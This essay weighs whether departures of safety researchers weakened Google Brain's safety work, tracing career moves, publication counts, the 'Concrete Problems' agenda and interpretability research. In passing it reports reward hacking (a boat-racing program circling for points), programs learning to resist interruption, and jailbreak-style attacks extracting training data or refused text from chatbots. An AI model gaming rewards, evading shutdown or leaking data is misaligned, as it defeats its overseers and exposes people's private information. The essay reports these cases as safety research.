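# Did the departure of safety-minded researchers weaken Google's own safety research?

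## Google's two AI labs and the safety researchers who left, 2016 to 2018

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm. In 2016 few people in the technology industry worked on it, and Google employed some of them. Over the next two years several researchers left Google Brain, the company's original deep learning research group, for OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had recently founded. The best known are Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who both later co-founded Anthropic. Seven people from OpenAI started Anthropic in early 2021, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022).

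It is hard to say whether the departures weakened Google's own safety research, because nobody has measured the effect directly. The indirect evidence includes career records, publication lists, interviews and team sizes. Career records show who left, roughly when, and what each person had been working on, and the pattern is less clear-cut than a safety team leaving together.

The answer depends largely on what "safety" covers. Long-term safety research aims to keep very capable future AI systems under control and acting as intended. Broad safety research also includes robustness, security, privacy, uncertainty and fairness, and much of that work concerns systems already in use. A lab's long-term research can weaken while its broad safety research grows, and researchers' moves from 2016 to 2018 suggest that something like this happened at Google Brain.

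### Two labs with different aims

Google ran two AI labs in this period. Google Brain worked mainly from California, and DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, was based in London. Google merged them into Google DeepMind in April 2023.

Catherine Olsson, an engineer who worked at OpenAI and then at Brain, compared Google's two labs in Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018), an interview for the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She recalled that DeepMind's motto was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Brain, she said, focused much less on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as wide as a person's. Its staff did basic research across the whole range of things machine learning might be good for, such as machine translation.

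Long-term safety worries are mostly about AGI, so a lab that sets out to build AGI has a clearer reason to hire people who worry about it than a lab that works on translation and image recognition. A year after he left Google, Amodei said in Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) that OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams and probably spent the most time thinking about AGI. He did not mention a safety team at Brain.

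Both Google labs nevertheless put out safety work in 2016. DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, wrote a paper called "Safely Interruptible Agents". It concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. As Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, summarised it, the problem was how to interrupt such a program or shut it down without unintended consequences. (One such consequence would be a program that learns to avoid interruption, because interruption costs it reward.)

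Brain's contribution, a research agenda titled "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", followed in June. It carried Google Brain's name, but only three of its six authors, Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google. John Schulman was at OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley whom Brockman had welcomed to OpenAI in May, in *Team update*.

The paper set out five problems:

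- negative side effects, where a system damages things that its objective leaves out;
- reward hacking, where it finds a way to score well without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when human attention is scarce;
- safe exploration, or how to let it try new things without irreversible harm;
- distributional shift, where it meets conditions unlike those in its training data.

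Amodei later gave Wiblin an example of reward hacking. In a boat-racing game, the program earned points for passing targets along the course. It found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without ever finishing the race.

Krakovna's summary of the paper, Google Brain's first well-known safety agenda, is dated 22 June 2016. Amodei, the paper's co-lead author, says he joined OpenAI "around" July. He therefore left Google within weeks of publication, when he had hardly begun any work there that might have built on the paper.

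### Who left and who arrived

Most of OpenAI's hiring from Google Brain had nothing to do with safety. Popular Science's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Continues To Poach Talent* listed Amodei among several recruits and noted that OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, had also worked at Brain. Yaroslav Bulatov, for example, whom OpenAI introduced in January 2017, had built a system at Google for reading house numbers. The table includes only people who worked on safety, in the long-term or the broad sense, before or after they moved.

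| When | Who | Move | Main work around the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Ian Goodfellow | Google Brain to OpenAI | Generative models, adversarial examples |
| July 2016 | Dario Amodei | Google Brain to OpenAI | Long-term safety |
| March 2017 | Ian Goodfellow | OpenAI to Google Brain | Adversarial examples, privacy |
| Between July 2017 and November 2018 | Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain to OpenAI's safety team | Theorem proving at Brain, long-term safety at OpenAI |
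| 2018 | Nicholas Carlini | PhD to Google Brain | Adversarial machine learning |
| By November 2018 | Catherine Olsson | OpenAI to Google Brain | Adversarial machine learning |
| Autumn 2018 | Chris Olah | Google Brain to OpenAI | Interpretability |

Amodei's departure is the clearest case. OpenAI announced his hiring in a notice that named Google Brain as his previous employer. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* (2016), a list of OpenAI's posts on the forum Hacker News, dates the notice to 16 August.

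Olah stayed more than two years longer, through 2017 and most of 2018, so the departures were not a single exodus in 2016. In the November 2018 interview, Olsson mentioned that Olah had "just announced" his move. Olah worked on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a neural network and why it gives the outputs it gives. He says in *Christopher Olah* that he went on to lead that work at OpenAI.

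At Brain, Irving co-led N2Formal, a project that used neural networks to prove theorems, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He then led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and later the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. The exact date of his move to OpenAI is unclear, but two interviews suggest it was between July 2017 and November 2018. In the first, Amodei described OpenAI's safety team as himself and Christiano. In the second, Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on the team, described Irving as a colleague who had proposed a safety method based on debate. Brain therefore lost a theorem-proving researcher who became known for safety elsewhere, and Google later regained him at its other lab, with the safety expertise he had acquired in the meantime. He has since moved to the UK's AI Security Institute and then, as 80,000 Hours reports, to a new research organisation called Resolution.

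Tom Brown's employment history is less clear. OpenAI's *Team update* of January 2017 introduced him as the co-founder of a start-up called Grouper and a former engineer at MoPub, a mobile advertising company, and did not mention Google. He was still at OpenAI that July. If he worked at Google Brain, it was presumably after that, and he then returned to OpenAI when he left. The table omits him because he does not belong on a list of people whom OpenAI lured away from Google in 2016.

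Ian Goodfellow is the most important of the researchers who moved in the other direction, to Google. He is known for work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered or chosen to make a model err, such as a photograph with tiny changes that lead a classifier to name the wrong object. He joined OpenAI in the spring of 2016, according to its *Team++*, and stayed about eleven months, by the dates in the encyclopedia entry *Ian Goodfellow*. He said he returned to Google because most of his collaborators on adversarial examples and privacy worked there. At Brain he led a research group on adversarial machine learning, according to ITU's *Ian Goodfellow*. He left for Apple in April 2019 and later returned to Google by joining DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Apple's office policy drives a leading AI researcher to Google's Deepmind*.

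Carlini came to Brain straight from his doctorate. Seven years later, in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he called it "a dream job" and announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Olsson worked for OpenAI temporarily in 2016, had joined its staff full-time by January 2017, and was on Goodfellow's team at Brain by late 2018.

That makes four moves out and three in. These totals are nearly useless as a measure, because they cover only people prominent enough to leave a public trace. Arrivals at Brain are probably undercounted more than departures, since OpenAI announced its recruits by name when it was small and large companies seldom do that for individual researchers.

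The kind of work these researchers did is more informative than how many left or arrived. Amodei and Olah, who cared about long-term safety, left and did not return. The three who joined or came back all worked on adversarial machine learning. Brain was replacing one kind of safety researcher with another, though probably no one there planned this.

### What the leavers said, and how much there was to lose

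In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin why he had joined OpenAI. He thought it had a number of very talented researchers and was a good environment for thinking about safety in the context of current AI research. He also said that a large fraction of his colleagues thought in terms of eventually reaching AGI, and that most at least supported safety work, even if many doubted that anyone could do anything concrete about it yet.

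He made no complaint about Google, but that is weak evidence that he had none. He was speaking from OpenAI's office, as an OpenAI employee, in an interview that doubled as a recruitment call, and people in that position rarely criticize a former employer with which they still hope to collaborate. The reasons he gave were about what attracted him to OpenAI, and they fit a researcher who wanted colleagues with the same long-range concerns and found more of them there. Olah's published summary of his career and LawZero's biography of Irving list their employers but give no reasons for the moves.

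Olsson moved in the opposite direction, from OpenAI to Google Brain, and her account complicates sorting people by employer. She said that once she reached OpenAI, her impression was that not many people were thinking very seriously about the long term, which led her to keep it in view as she steered her career. At Google Brain, she looked for gaps in the team that she could fill. She defended adversarial examples as a toy problem on which the field could sharpen its ideas before more powerful systems arrived. A count by research topic would put her under broad safety research, though her motives were partly long-term.

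When Wiblin asked Amodei which organisations he might recommend to someone who wanted to enter the field, Amodei called Brain a more "decentralized" group that worked on a wider set of topics. He named one person there who thought about safety, Olah.

If a former insider could name only Olah a year after leaving, Brain cannot have had much of a long-term safety programme in 2016. "Concrete Problems" lists three Google researchers, which also suggests a small effort. Losing two of the three would be a very large proportional loss, but those two had no team around them, and Google had no established programme for their exits to break up. How much the loss mattered depends on how much a couple of founders can do in a field this new, which is probably a lot.

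Amodei's remark, however, is decent evidence about long-term safety research at Brain but poor evidence about safety research in the broader sense. He was giving quick advice to job-seekers and was not trying to list every safety researcher. He did not name Goodfellow, who had been back at Google for four months. Yet earlier in the same conversation, he had listed adversarial examples among the safety problems that deserved more attention and had mentioned Goodfellow as the person who worked on them. His answer therefore missed at least one researcher he would have counted under a wider definition.

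OpenAI did not have many more safety researchers. In July 2017 it had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due within weeks. Amodei put the number actively doing technical safety work at three or four. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that by November 2018 the team had grown to about six, with a couple more people due to join. In the same interview, Olsson said the group she worked with at Brain, which studied adversarial machine learning, had eight to ten people. By those figures, that group was larger than OpenAI's whole safety team when Olah was preparing to leave Google.

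### Where safety research begins and ends

Anyone who thinks that adversarial examples are not really safety research, or not the part that matters, will object to that comparison. Whether Google's safety research weakened depends more on this disagreement than on any single departure.

Wiblin asked Olsson what safety work Brain did. She replied that if AI safety means the community of people who use that phrase for their work, then there was "really not much happening" at Brain. But if the goal is to be able to specify what an AI system should do, inspect and change it, and have some assurance about how it will behave, she said Brain and its neighbours at Google were doing plenty. Olah and a group called People + AI Research worked on interpretability. Others worked on robustness, fairness, and preventing systems from leaking users' data. Some of the teams that generated music and art were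 looking into ways of learning from people's preferences. Olsson thought unfair systems were already clear evidence of machines out of line with human values, and that giving them more power would not make the problem go away.

In the guide accompanying the interview, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Olsson similarly notes that some research teams work on problems related to AI safety, such as verifying the behaviour of neural networks, without thinking of themselves as focused on it. Pushmeet Kohli, who worked on robustness at DeepMind, went further. According to a summary by Wiblin that Bensinger quotes, Kohli held that alignment and robustness problems turn up everywhere in the development of machine learning systems, which blurs the line between safety research and other research.

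Amodei had designed "Concrete Problems" to cover both sides of that line. He disliked treating short-term and long-term safety as rival subjects, and he looked for problems that arise in both. His example was distributional shift, which occurs today when an image system fails on kinds of photograph it rarely saw in training. It would also affect an AGI that learned in a simulation and then had to act in the real world, where many things are different and it may accidentally break some of them. On this view, making today's classifiers more robust is also a start on the long-term problem.

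This argument has some merit, but a solution to a small problem won't necessarily carry over to a large one with the same structure. Amodei conceded that short-term work might turn out not to generalise, and that very powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own. Someone has to check whether a method that works on image classifiers is relevant to AGI, and the people most inclined to check are those with long-term safety in mind. A lab with fifteen robustness researchers and nobody checking this has a strong programme in broad safety research and perhaps a weak one in long-term safety. The two therefore need separate counts, even though the border between them is blurry.

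### What "weakened" could mean

Google's safety research could have become weaker in at least three ways, and they need different evidence.

The simplest way the departures could have weakened Google's safety research is by leaving fewer people to do it. Judging by who joined and who left, Google lost researchers in long-term safety but probably gained them in adversarial machine learning.

Google may also have produced less safety research, or a different kind. Headcount is a poor measure of this, because a few people start most of the new directions in a young field, and a paper by someone who has left may still be useful to the old employer. Amodei's first big safety project at OpenAI is an example. In June 2017 he, Christiano and Brown published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Their method replaces a hand-written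 reward with one learned from human choices. A person watches two short video clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what the person would prefer, and the program trains on those predictions. With about half an hour of human clicking, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. Within a year of leaving Google Brain, Amodei was doing safety research with DeepMind, which Google also owned.

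The last possibility is that Google's products and decisions lost some influence from people who cared about safety. Published papers do not make up for this loss, because reading a researcher's work does not give that researcher a part in the company's decisions. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI as an institution believed that those at the forefront of AI are better able to build safety into the final system. By the same reasoning, Google, with its enormous base of users, was a good place for a safety researcher to stay. The distinction between research and influence also came up in a later forum debate about where safety researchers should work, *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*. One commenter held that alignment research has value wherever people do it, so long as they publish. Others cared more about which company an insider could hope to change, and one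 doubted that a place as large and bureaucratic as Google DeepMind would be the easier one.

It is doubtful that the researchers who left had much influence over Google's products. Olsson said that Brain was not a product team. Employing people who understand a problem also does not guarantee that a company's products will avoid it. Amodei's own example of distributional shift came from Google's photo software, which labelled a picture of a Black person "gorilla" after training on photographs that mostly showed white people. He recalled that the developers had given some thought to that kind of failure beforehand but still got no warning from the network.

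### What would have happened had they stayed

The same problem arises under all three meanings. Judging whether the departures weakened Google's research requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had the researchers stayed, which nobody can observe. Comparing Google before and after the departures does not solve this, because the whole field was growing quickly.

Headcounts from before and after the departures can't show whether they left Google with fewer safety researchers than it would otherwise have had. In an invented example, Brain has three people working on long-term safety in 2016 and six in 2019. The departures left it four researchers short if the original three would have built a team of ten by 2019, but made no difference to the total if the lab would have had six anyway.

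Knowing how replaceable these researchers were would settle the question. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei was asked, in effect, why industry would not do safety research anyway, given that companies want their systems to do as they are told. He answered that work on safety and transparency is difficult and pays off more in the long run than in the short, so companies will tend to invest too little in it. He added that the field had many more promising directions than researchers, so what gets explored depends heavily on what researchers happen to be interested in. If that is right, a company that loses a researcher with an unusual interest may well hire a replacement who does not share it. Amodei was hardly a neutral judge of how much people like him matter, but the moves at Brain, where researchers focused on long-term safety left and adversarial machine learning researchers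 joined, are what one would expect if he was right.

Brain's loose organisation probably made this worse. In a decentralised lab, a researcher can take up interpretability or long-term safety without needing much permission, which is presumably part of how "Concrete Problems" came to be written at Brain. For the same reason, when that researcher leaves, no manager has a vacancy in long-term safety to fill. A lab with a dedicated team, such as DeepMind, has a position for a successor.

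However, the researchers who left might have achieved less had they stayed. At OpenAI, Amodei could hire for safety, and the team tripled in about sixteen months. It is unknown whether Brain would have let him build anything similar. If not, Google would have kept one frustrated researcher, and the wider field, including Google, would have lost some of the work he did elsewhere.

A further difficulty, perhaps the most serious, is that people do not leave at random. If Amodei went to OpenAI because few of his colleagues at Brain shared his concerns, then Brain was already short of long-term safety researchers in July 2016, and that shortage helped cause his departure. His leaving could still have made the shortage worse, but a shortage that existed both before and after he left is weak evidence that his leaving caused it.

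## Safety papers from Google Brain before and after the departures

When Amodei left in July 2016, Google Brain had published almost nothing on long-term safety except "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", though it had published rather more on safety in the broad sense.

The broad work went back to 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues, several of them at Google, introduced the term "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a method that takes little computation to make one from any photograph. The method finds which direction of change in each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then moves every pixel a small step that way. The new image is x + ε·sign(∇J), where x is the original image, J is the error, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels,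 and ε is the size of the step. In the paper's example, the network labelled a picture a panda with 57.7% confidence before the change and a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after it, though a person can see no difference. By the summer of 2016 Google researchers were also working on privacy. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) showed how to train a network so that the result depends very little on any single record in the data.

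By 2016, Google Brain had one well-known paper on long-term safety and an established line of work on robustness and privacy, and any later decline has to be measured against that.

### A yearly count by one outside reader

From 2016 a pseudonymous donor with a background in institutional investment published a long review of AI safety research every December. To help people decide where to donate, the reviewer sorted the year's papers by organisation, summarised and judged them, and compared each organisation's output with its budget. The reviews are useful here because each one appeared at the end of the year it covered, so the reviewer could not have chosen papers based on who would later found Anthropic.

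The 2018 edition gave Google Brain a section, but the 2017, 2019 and 2021 editions did not. That section had three items, all on adversarial examples, while the same edition listed eight items under DeepMind and five under OpenAI.

In 2017 none of the three labs had a section. The reviewer called the human-preferences paper by OpenAI and DeepMind possibly the best of the year, mentioned some other DeepMind work in passing, and did not discuss Brain. The 2019 edition covered six pieces under DeepMind and four under OpenAI, and credited Brain only with helping on an article that recommended careers in information security. In 2021 DeepMind and OpenAI had three items each, and Brain again had no section. Anthropic, founded that year, had one even though its first publication missed the reviewer's cut-off by a day.

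These totals are rough. OpenAI's five items in 2018 included its charter, a blog post and an analysis of how fast the computing power used in AI was growing. DeepMind's eight included a spreadsheet of misbehaving programs and an account of the precautions Google took when it let software control the cooling of its data centres. If one counts only technical papers on controlling advanced AI, DeepMind had about four, OpenAI had two, and Brain had none, or one if its work on adversarial examples is generously included.

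Amodei co-wrote three of OpenAI's five items, and Irving, also formerly of Brain, was the lead author of one of those three. So a fair part of the work that made OpenAI look stronger than Brain in 2018 came from people who had recently left Brain.

The reviewer's method also counted against the kind of research Brain did. In the first edition, the reviewer tried to judge whether researchers with no particular concern about safety would have written each paper anyway. Many robustness papers fail that test, since companies want reliable classifiers for commercial reasons. In 2017 the reviewer was reluctant to give much credit to work on "local" safety that didn't address the big problems, believing it probably brought unsafe AI closer. The reviewer gave little weight in any year to work on unfair or biased systems. Even in 2018, the reviewer praised Brain's papers partly for their likely relevance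 to AGI. The reviewer also did this work around a full-time job, could only sample the output of large groups, and apologised for omissions.

The reviewer looked for long-term safety research every year, and kept finding it at DeepMind but hardly ever at Brain. The review's donor audience does not easily explain this gap. Donors cannot give money to Google, so a guide for them had little reason to cover its research, but DeepMind belonged to Google too, and the reviewer still found six DeepMind pieces worth discussing in 2019.

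The reviews are a poor guide to broad safety research, and they sometimes missed Brain's part in long-term work too. In 2021 Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, in effect a successor to "Concrete Problems", which Schulman and Steinhardt had co-written. Carlini was at Google Brain, but the reviewer listed the paper under a research centre at Berkeley, so it did not count towards Google's total.

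### What Brain published on robustness, uncertainty and privacy

The three Brain items of 2018 are part of one argument about what adversarial examples are for. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) described a contest in which some teams submitted programs that alter images to fool classifiers, and others submitted classifiers built to resist them. The organisers then ran the two against each other. As in most research of the time, the attacker could change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount.

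*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) compared papers on defences with the real threats those papers cited, and concluded that most of them dealt with abstract games unconnected to any specific security problem. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over instead of computing an invisible pattern for it. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, redraw it or pick another picture. The paper sorted attackers by how much freedom they have, from those limited to changes nobody can see to those who can submit anything, and urged researchers to specify what their imagined attacker wants, knows and can do. Goodfellow, one of the field's founders, had done as much as anyone to popularise the version of the problem limited to small changes, so the paper was partly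 a criticism of his own field.

Brown, Carlini, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to put that advice into practice with the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge. The task is to tell a bird from a bicycle, which is trivial for a person. The attacker may submit any image that human judges agree plainly shows one or the other. The defender's classifier may decline to answer when it is unsure, though not too often on ordinary pictures, and the defender loses if the classifier makes a single confident mistake.

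This rule makes the contest a test of worst-case performance. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time does very well on a standard benchmark but loses here, because the attacker only has to find one exception. Long-term safety researchers care about worst cases for the same reason: a very capable system that behaves well on average could still do something irreversible once. Christiano, then at OpenAI, was a co-author. Brown and Olsson announced the challenge for Google Brain. Brown had been publishing from Google since at least December 2017, when he, Mané and colleagues described a printed sticker that causes image classifiers to label an image as a toaster. So Mané, the remaining Google author of "Concrete Problems", was by then working on adversarial examples.

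Another Google group, Ovadia, Fertig, Ren and colleagues, studied what happens to a classifier's calibration when the data change after training, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). A classifier gives a confidence with each answer, and a well-calibrated one is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight.

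They trained networks on images, newsgroup messages and records of clicks on advertisements, using several popular methods for estimating uncertainty, then tested them on data that was gradually less like the training data. For photographs, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. Every method got worse as the distortion grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not predict good calibration on distorted data. A popular correction, which rescales a finished network's confidence using a sample of familiar data, did well at first but fell far behind as the shift grew. The most reliable method overall, and one of the simplest, was to train several networks from different random starting points and average their predictions. About five networks gave most of the benefit.

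A developer therefore cannot check a system's confidence before release and assume the result will hold afterwards. None of the experiments involved anything like AGI, but the question came directly from the agenda Amodei and Olah had left behind, and one of the authors worked at DeepMind.

Carlini's best-known work from these years concerns privacy. Language models learn from huge collections of text, some of it personal, and many people assumed that a model trained on so much would rarely memorize any one passage word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2020) tested this on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released. They generated 600,000 passages, 200,000 by each of three methods, and looked for those to which the model assigned a suspiciously high probability. One test compared that probability with a smaller model's.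 If the large model gives a string of digits a much higher probability than the small one does, that exact string was probably in its training data.

The researchers checked 1,800 of the most suspicious passages and found that 604, about a third, were copied from the training data. Some contained real people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses, and the model had memorised some strings that appeared in only one document. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorised more. OpenAI staff, including Brown, who had returned there by then, co-wrote the paper and helped check the passages against the data.

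This line of work continued through the merger. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes began to reproduce training text. The team recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 of queries. ChatGPT had previously seemed to reveal much less of its training text than models without its additional training in how to behave. That additional training had evidently hidden the memorised text without removing it, and training an AI system to be safe could likewise hide unsafe behaviour without removing it.

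Under a broad definition of safety research, Brain's work did not decline after 2016. Brain published influential work on three subjects and continued to do so after Goodfellow left in April 2019. The donor discussed neither the uncertainty paper nor the GPT-2 paper in the reviews for the relevant years.

### The five problems after 2016

"Concrete Problems" gives a convenient list for checking which parts of Brain's own agenda Brain went on to pursue. Researchers everywhere took the list up quickly. The same donor counted about 95 papers in 2017 that addressed it. DeepMind made the most systematic response. Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of small computer games in which a program moves around a grid and can fail in specific ways. The games covered side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift, so four of the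 five problems from the Brain paper now had simple tests, and those tests came from London. (Few people used them at first. A year later the donor could find only one paper that cited the games and had also run them.)

Brain clearly kept working on **distributional shift**. In addition to the work on uncertainty, D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020) at Google trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. They reported in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the classifiers scored almost the same on the standard test but noticeably differently on distorted images. A developer therefore cannot use the standard test to decide which of the 50 to trust in unfamiliar conditions. DeepMind and OpenAI also worked on robustness, but Brain was at least their equal in this area.

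Brain also did some work on **safe exploration**. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu, Ibarz and Levine, 2017) trained a simulated robot both to carry out a task and to return to where it started. The return skill took over when it predicted that the robot was about to reach a position it could not return from. The main aim was to save people from resetting robots by hand, and safety was a secondary benefit. OpenAI treated the problem more directly as a matter of safety. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) released a set of hazardous simulated tasks for measuring how much damage a program does while it is still learning.

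Most of the work on **negative side effects** moved to DeepMind. Krakovna, Orseau, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, proposed penalizing a program whenever its actions make other situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. A robot would be penalized for breaking a vase, because no later action can restore it, but hardly at all for moving it. Brain researchers returned to a similar idea three years later. Grinsztajn, Ferret, Pietquin and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a network, without human labels, to predict which of two moments from a program's experience came first. If the order is easy to predict, something irreversible has probably happened, and if it isn't, the program can probably go back and forth between the two moments. This seems to have been a single project at Brain,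 whereas some DeepMind researchers worked on side effects for years.

DeepMind also did the most to study **reward hacking** as a subject in its own right. Krakovna's spreadsheet listed 45 cases by late 2018, and Everitt and Hutter (2019) analysed a more extreme version in which a program interferes with the process that delivers its reward. At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained language models to score well with an automated judge and found that real quality first rose and then fell as the models learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

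Brain's contribution came from a project on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu, Bahdanau and colleagues (2017) took a network that had learned to write melodies from real tunes and rewarded it for following rules of music theory. To keep this training from erasing what the network had learned from the real tunes, they penalised it for diverging from the original network. In effect, the training maximised r − β·log(π/p), where r is the reward, π and p are the probabilities that the new and original networks give to a melody, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Two years later, OpenAI's safety researchers used the same kind of penalty when they trained language models on human preferences, and it became a standard part of that method. A count of safety papers would leave out *Sequence Tutor*, though it probably did more for the safety of deployed systems than many of the papers counted.

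The departures are easiest to see in **scalable oversight**. At OpenAI, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a person could supervise a hard task by splitting it into easier ones and using AI help on each. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI Safety via Debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Leike, Krueger, Everitt and colleagues (2018) set out DeepMind's plan to train AI assistants that help people judge what other AI systems do.

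Brain had no comparable work on scalable oversight. Some of its researchers did train a network on people's reactions, filming viewers as they looked at its sketches and adjusting it towards drawings that made them smile. In 2022 Google used ratings from paid workers to train its LaMDA chatbot to filter out unsafe replies. Scalable oversight is about supervising models when people can't easily tell good results from bad ones, which wasn't a problem in either project.

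### Did the exits cause the gap?

Brain published few long-term safety papers after 2016, but it had published few before that too. The drop from one major paper to none is very small, so it is weak evidence that Brain published less because the people who would have written such papers had left.

The paper counts are too small to settle much. Google Brain began in 2011 and had produced one such paper by mid-2016, about five years later. At that rate, one would expect roughly 1.4 more before the merger in April 2023. If papers arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in that period is e^(−1.4), or about 25%, so even a complete absence of later papers would need no special explanation.

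But if the count starts in 2015, when Amodei joined Google, the rate was at least one paper a year, the expected number is nearly seven, and the chance of seeing none is about one in a thousand. The same paper therefore supports opposite conclusions depending on the start date. Starting in 2015 is arguably better, since nobody at Brain had been trying to write such papers before then. However, a rate counted from 2015 measures how productive Amodei and his co-authors were, and is weak evidence about Brain as an institution. To conclude from it that the exits mattered, one has to assume that those particular people were the source of the work.

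Within about three years of leaving, Amodei helped write papers on human preferences, amplification, debate and safe exploration. Had he stayed and worked at anything like that pace, Brain would have had a visible long-term safety programme. Yet Christiano, who co-wrote the first three, never worked at Google, and Irving, another regular collaborator, was also at OpenAI by then. It seems unlikely that Amodei could have written the same papers at Brain, but he might well have written others, and he could have worked with DeepMind's researchers from either place.

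In the donor's reviews, Brain had no section in 2017, three items in 2018 and no section in 2019. This pattern does not fit well with the idea that Amodei's exit ended Brain's visible safety work, which would have made the lab fade from the reviews after 2016. Goodfellow, Brown and Olsson were all at Brain in 2018. Goodfellow left for Apple in 2019, and Brown and Olsson both later went to Anthropic. These later departures fit the reviews better than Amodei's does, though three items are too few to prove much about any of them.

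Some of Brain's researchers still worked on long-term questions. In March 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Brain, argued in the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that more intelligent systems may behave less coherently, and so be less likely to pursue one harmful goal consistently. That June, Carlini, Nasr, Choquette-Choo and colleagues examined in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* whether chatbots trained to be harmless stay harmless under attack. They found that specially altered images could make models that accept pictures produce text they had been trained to refuse. By then, ten years of research on adversarial examples had become directly relevant to whether people can control AI systems, much as Olsson had hoped in 2018.

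The departures probably had a narrow effect, which was to prevent Brain from developing a programme on scalable oversight. The people who wanted to build one left, and nobody at Brain took their place. There is less reason to think the departures held back work on side effects and reward hacking. Brain had described those problems but done little about them, and DeepMind, which already had researchers on related questions, might have taken the lead on both even if Amodei had stayed.

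## Interpretability research at Google after Chris Olah left

Google had the most to lose in interpretability, although it was not one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei had hardly anyone at Brain to work with on long-term safety, whereas Olah had co-authors, shared software and a series of well-known results when he moved to OpenAI in the autumn of 2018.

Brain had two main lines of interpretability research by then. Olah and his colleagues tried to find out what the parts of a network respond to, without deciding beforehand what that might be. Been Kim and her colleagues started from ideas people already have, such as stripes or a symptom of an eye disease, and measured whether a network relied on them. Most of the researchers in Olah's line of work left Google within about eighteen months of his move, while those in Kim's stayed.

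### Making a picture of what a neuron responds to

Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recalled on Google's research blog that Olah's line of research grew out of DeepDream, a program Google released in 2015 for making psychedelic images. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described how to use the same idea to examine a network that classifies photographs.

The method starts with random noise and a chosen unit of the network, such as one neuron. A program calculates which small change to each pixel would make the neuron respond more strongly, makes that change, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The same kind of calculation produces adversarial examples, and with no further constraint the result is similar: the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron but never occur in photographs. Researchers therefore add a penalty for unnatural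 images. In general form, the method looks for

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets how much that matters. A simple choice of R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also blurs real edges. For most of their pictures, Olah and his co-authors got the same effect less directly. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive such changes could build up.

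Photographs that excite the neuron are easier to use, but they also show whatever usually appears beside the thing it responds to. Generated images can mislead too. One made a neuron appear to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images at once, with a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. The article suggested that single neurons may therefore be the wrong units for understanding a network, and researchers were still debating this in 2026.

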